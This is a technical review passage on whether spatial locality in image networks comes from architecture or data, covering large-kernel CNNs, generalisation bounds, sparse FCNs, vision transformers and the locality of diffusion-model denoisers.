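Larger filters also improved ImageNet accuracy in two CNN designs from 2022. ConvNeXt, which borrows several ideas from transformers, uses 7 by 7 filters where earlier networks typically used 3 by 3. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* introduced RepLKNet, with filters of up to 31 by 31, to test whether large filters could close the performance gap between CNNs and transformers.

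The bounds do not imply that smaller filters give lower test error, because they limit only the generalisation gap. For one layer with average pooling, going from 3 by 3 to 31 by 31 filters multiplies the complexity term by about 10 at equal norms. Test error can still fall if the larger filters reduce training error by more than they increase the gap. Larger filters may also need smaller output weights, as in the earlier example with a single bright pixel.

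These networks also limit the number of weights in their large filters by making them "depth-wise", which means that each filter reads a single channel. A 31 by 31 depth-wise filter has 961 weights, fewer than the 1,152 in an ordinary 3 by 3 filter that reads 128 channels. RepLKNet also has a 5 by 5 filter alongside each large one during training, and the two are merged afterwards. The smaller filter gives the central pixels extra influence during training, so the design still favours nearby pixels even though its filters are wide.

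Neyshabur trained ResNet18 with filters of different sizes on three smaller data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), with and without a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The penalty improved accuracy at every filter size, but most for large filters, which suggests that large filters had more weights that the network was better off without.

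## Does locality come from the architecture or from the images?

Locality can come from either. Networks can become local during training even if their architecture does not require it, because nearby pixels in images are related. But in the experiments on photographs below, fully connected networks (FCNs) learned local filters only with a penalty on their weights or a convolutional starting point. On artificial images they learned local filters without either, but were trained on very large numbers of examples.

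The bounds in earlier sections treat locality as a restriction that the architecture imposes before training. If training on images makes an unrestricted network local anyway, these bounds explain only part of a CNN's advantage. A CNN could still need far fewer examples, however, if an unrestricted network becomes local only after training on a great many images.

### Local filters from a sparsity penalty

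Neyshabur trained the shallow FCN from the previous section with β-LASSO, a method that favours networks with few nonzero weights. Each training step also moves every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount, then sets any weight whose magnitude is below a threshold to zero. The method uses no information about which pixels are neighbours. The table gives test accuracies in per cent after 4,000 passes through the training images.

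| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, ordinary training | 78.6 | 51.4 | 91.8 |
| FCN, penalty without threshold | 82.5 | 55.6 | 93.8 |
| FCN, penalty and threshold | 85.2 | 59.6 | 94.1 |
| LCN, ordinary training | 85.9 | 62.0 | 94.0 |
| CNN, ordinary training | 87.1 | 62.5 | 93.4 |

On CIFAR-10, β-LASSO closed about nine tenths of the gap between the FCN and the locally connected network (LCN). It also left fewer nonzero weights in the first layer than the LCN has. Each filter covered a small neighbourhood but skipped some pixels in it, perhaps because adjacent pixels contain nearly the same information. With ordinary training, the filters stayed dense, although neighbouring weights had similar values. Neyshabur did not try to make the network learn weight sharing.

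The penalty treats all pixels alike, so the neighbourhoods must come from the training data. But Neyshabur also augmented the data, and changes such as shifts add information about which pixels are neighbours. The experiment therefore doesn't show how local the filters would become if trained on the original photographs alone.

All the networks were trained on the full data sets. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to training on 2 to 3.4 times as many images, by the previous section's rough conversion. The d² lower bound for FCNs does not apply here, because the penalty breaks the rotation symmetry.

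### What a bound charges for finding the pattern

Neyshabur also gives a bound for networks that find their own pattern of connections. It uses the number of bits B needed to describe the trained network in a code chosen before training. Few networks can have short descriptions, so the guarantee has to cover few alternatives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most

√( (B + ln(2/δ)) / (2N) ).

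The description of a sparse FCN has to list the position of every nonzero weight as well as its value. The next table applies this to the single layer of the running example, with 16 bits per value, N = 50,000 and δ = 0.01. (When training finds the pattern, the theorem adds a small term, which hardly matters here.)

| Trained layer | Bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| FCN, all weights in use | 16.8 million | 13 |
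| FCN in which training finds 9,216 connections | 453,000 | 2.1 |
| LCN, the same connections fixed in advance | 147,000 | 1.2 |
| FCN in which training finds 9,216 connections with nine shared values | 214,000 | 1.5 |
| CNN, one 3 by 3 filter | 144 | 0.04 |

Only the last bound is non-vacuous, but the ratios are still informative. For the same bound, an FCN that learns the local connections needs about three times as many examples as the LCN, while an FCN that uses all its weights needs 114 times as many. In this type of bound, a network can therefore get much of the benefit of locality by learning local connections.

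Weight sharing is different because, even if training leaves the FCN with only nine distinct weight values, its description must still record which value goes where. The FCN therefore needs more than 1,400 times as many examples as the CNN for the same bound. Neyshabur concludes that sharing helps only if its pattern has a short description.

These upper bounds don't show that training will find the pattern, though it does with the oversized filters in Mori and Weber's model.

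### Starting from a convolutional network

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 and saved copies of it at different stages. They then rewrote each copy as an FCN by writing its filters out as large, mostly zero matrices, and trained it further with every entry free to change.

The CNN had three convolutional layers and reached about 72% accuracy after 150 passes through the data, without augmentation. A fully connected network (FCN) of the same size with ordinary random weights reached 55% or 57.5% (the paper gives both figures). Starting the FCN from the untrained CNN's weights raised its accuracy to 62.5%. When the FCN started from a CNN that had trained for about 20 passes, it became more accurate than the fully trained CNN. D'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional restrictions help mainly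 early in training.

The FCNs that started from a CNN stayed close to it. Weights outside the original patches accounted for at most 8% of the total norm, compared with about 97% in the ordinary FCN. The weights inside the patches hardly changed, so the copies of each filter remained nearly equal and weight sharing was approximately preserved. The new weights outside the patches formed silhouettes of objects. They were useless for classification on their own, but could improve accuracy considerably when combined with the local filters.

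So gradient descent preserves locality once it is there. The ordinary FCN trained on the same images did not become local, so the experiment does not show that images create locality. The further training also used a learning rate one tenth of the CNN's, which may partly explain why the weights moved so little.

The gain of at least 5 points from an untrained CNN is harder to interpret. It could come from the local pattern or from starting with most weights at zero. A control with the same number of zeros in random places would distinguish between these explanations.

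### Local filters from sharp edges

Starting from random weights, an FCN can develop local filters without any penalty if the images have the right statistics. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, using artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. They drew smooth random patterns and passed each pixel through a function that levels off at both ends, which turns gradual changes into sharp edges. The network had to distinguish two classes of image, one in which brightness varied over about 3 pixels and one in which it varied over about 6.

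A network with 100 hidden units reached more than 98% accuracy. About half of the units had all their large weights in one small region of the image, and the rest had wave-like weights across the whole image.

Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance. These images kept the correlation between every pair of pixels but lost the sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became local.

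A simplified model with a single unit explains the difference. Leaving out constants, the average change in the unit's weights w is

C·w + T(w, w, w),

where C is the covariance of the pixels. T measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their pairwise correlations imply, and for Gaussian images it is zero. When the statistics are the same at every position, C only strengthens or weakens the waves that make up w. The first term therefore selects a few waves, which extend across the whole image, and only the second can favour a small region. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the second term, the unit did not become local.

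Weight sharing also appeared, at least approximately. The local filters had similar shapes, their centres were spread over the whole image, and they resembled the filters of a CNN trained on the same task.

But the networks whose filters covered the image trained on a very large number of examples: 100,000 per pixel, or 40 million for images of 20 by 20 pixels. In another run, with 400 pixels in a row, the filters began to localise after roughly 40,000 examples. Ingrosso and Goldt did not look for the smallest sufficient number, but they expect a network to need a lot of data to learn statistics of this kind. A CNN has local filters before training. They also point out that FCNs do not develop this structure in ordinary image classification without special techniques, so sharp edges in photographs are apparently not enough at the usual number of examples.

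### Transformers that learn which patches belong together

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) prove in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* that transformers can discover spatial structure through training, under strong assumptions about the data. They assume that the patches of every image fall into the same fixed groups, for example 196 patches in 49 groups of four. In each image, the patches in one randomly chosen group all contain the same pattern, with a plus or minus sign that gives the label. Each patch in the other groups usually contains only noise, but sometimes contains the pattern with a random sign.

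These misleading patches outnumber the patches in the signal group, so a weighted sum over all patches gets at least one label in eight wrong. A network can do better only if it uses some information about the groups.

The transformer in the proof has one layer, and the attention from one patch to another depends only on their positions. Jelassi and colleagues prove that gradient descent makes every patch attend most strongly to the patches in its own group, and that the test error approaches zero. Patches in the same group have the same sign whenever their group carries the signal, while patches in different groups have matching signs only by chance. The gradient therefore strengthens attention within groups much faster than between them.

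The result depends on the structure of the images as well as the labels. When Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer on patches of pure Gaussian noise, with labels determined by a CNN, it reached low test error without learning the CNN's groups.

The groups also don't have to consist of neighbours. Jelassi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 images into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and shuffled the blocks in the same way in every image. A vision transformer with 2 by 2 patches was as accurate as on the original images, while two CNNs did much worse. The transformer's learned position codes looked disordered, but once the researchers undid the shuffle, nearby patches had similar codes. The locality in these codes must have come from the images. The transformer did not have to learn weight sharing, because it applies the same weights to every patch from the start.

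Jelassi and colleagues also consider a trained transformer that keeps its attention weights and moves to a second task with the same groups but a different pattern. They prove that the number of examples it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of patches. A method with no information about the groups needs at least some power of the number of patches itself. This may partly explain why transformers do so well after pre-training on large image collections. For the first task, the theorem requires a number of examples that is polynomial in the size of a patch, but it does not specify the power, so we can't compare it with what a CNN would need.

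### A perfect denoiser reproduces its training images

The most direct dispute about the source of locality concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. During training, a network receives images with added noise and learns to estimate the originals. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A noisy image has the form

x = √a · z + √(1 − a) · noise,

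where z is the original and a ranges from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise).

For a finite training set, a formula gives the estimate with the smallest possible average squared error. It is a weighted average of the training images z₁, …, z_N:

estimate = Σᵢ Wᵢ zᵢ, with Wᵢ proportional to exp( −‖x − √a · zᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a)) ).

When little noise is left, one image dominates this average. Suppose that 1 − a = 0.01 and that the squared distances in the formula are 10 for one training image and 10.2 for the next closest. The first image then has e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight as the second. Each step moves x closer to the first image and increases that image's weight further, until the output is an exact copy. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that a diffusion model can therefore produce original images only by failing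 to reach the optimum of its training objective.

They propose that CNNs fail in a useful way because of locality and translation equivariance. Under these two restrictions, the estimate for pixel j can depend only on the patch φⱼ(x) around it, and the rule has to be the same at every position. The best possible estimate is then

estimate for pixel j = Σ_q W_q q₀, with W_q proportional to exp( −‖φⱼ(x) − √a · q‖² / (2(1 − a)) ).

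Here q runs over the patches at all positions in all training images (about 51 million for CIFAR-10 with wrap-around edges), and q₀ is the central pixel of q. The formula is the same as before, with patches in place of images. Each pixel now converges to the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Distant pixels can match patches from different images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

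Kamb and Ganguli give the example of a training set with just two images, one black and one white. With 3 by 3 patches, every pixel in the output must have the majority colour of its patch. A 32 by 32 image meets this condition if it is divided into 16 bands of two rows, each entirely black or entirely white. This pattern alone allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 images.

Locality lets the model combine patches from different training images, but without equivariance each patch has to stay in its original position. With equivariance alone, the model can produce only shifted copies of the training images.

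Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with trained CNNs that started from the same noise. Across four data sets and two types of CNN, the median r² between the predicted and actual images ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. For one network trained on faces, the version without equivariance fitted better. The formula also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs, which arise because nothing keeps distant parts of the image consistent. For a network with attention layers, the median r² was still about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies training images.

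But the formula needs a patch size for each noise level, and Kamb and Ganguli measured these sizes in the trained networks. The close match therefore supports their account of what locality does, but not of where it comes from. One measurement suggests a cause besides the architecture. Each output pixel of a U-Net, a type of CNN, can depend on the whole image, yet late in generation the U-Nets used patches less than about 5 pixels wide.

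### Pixel correlations as the source of locality

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the locality comes from correlations between pixels and not from convolution. Their main evidence is the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, in which any output pixel may depend on any input pixel. For images with mean zero and covariance C, and noise of variance s², it is

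estimate = C (C + s²I)⁻¹ x,

where I is the identity matrix. An example with just two pixels shows how locality arises. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

| Noise variance s² | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The other pixel is almost as useful as the pixel itself when the noise is strong, but hardly matters when the noise is weak. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the other pixel's weight would be zero at any noise level. Correlations in photographs fall with distance, so the filter relies mainly on nearby pixels, and this neighbourhood shrinks as the noise decreases. Kamb and Ganguli found that it shrinks in the same way in trained CNNs.

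Lukoianov and colleagues found that deep denoisers have similar locality to the Wiener filter. They could also produce whatever non-local pattern they chose by training networks on images whose pixel statistics they had imperceptibly edited. This is strong evidence that the pattern comes from the data, because changing the data changed the pattern. They also report that the Wiener filter predicted a trained diffusion model's outputs better than all the recent formulas based on modifying the perfect denoiser. Kamb and Ganguli's formula did best once its patches were replaced with neighbourhoods derived from the data.

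Other work also suggests that locality comes from the data. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* imitates trained networks by combining local denoisers. Its summary mentions earlier findings that diffusion models with different architectures tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data.

This is compatible with Ingrosso and Goldt's finding that pairwise correlations can't make a filter local, because the weights in their classifier have a different task. A hidden unit there can learn just a few waves, each of which covers the whole image. A denoiser has to estimate every pixel, so for each one it combines all the waves into a sum that is large near that pixel and small elsewhere.

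Pixel correlations cannot fully explain locality. The perfect denoiser for the same training images is not local, since its weights depend on the whole noisy image. Something must keep the trained network from reaching that solution, whether the architecture, limited training or a tendency to learn simple functions first. The Wiener filter avoids copying the training images because it is linear and uses only their mean and covariance. Given a restriction like this, the images can determine which pixels matter. The architecture can also set a hard limit. In Kamb and Ganguli's other type of CNN, a ResNet, no output pixel could depend on more than a 17 by 17 block, whatever the correlations in the data.

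A network has a neighbourhood from the first image if its architecture imposes one, but has to estimate the neighbourhood from examples if it comes from correlations. For a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, the covariance has 524,800 separate entries, and estimating them all requires at least about a thousand images. If the statistics are the same at every position, a network with shared weights can pool all pixel pairs with the same separation. This leaves at most 1,024 numbers to estimate, and each image provides many examples of each. Weight sharing could therefore greatly reduce the number of images needed to learn locality, but the experiments on diffusion models described here did not vary the number of training images to test this.
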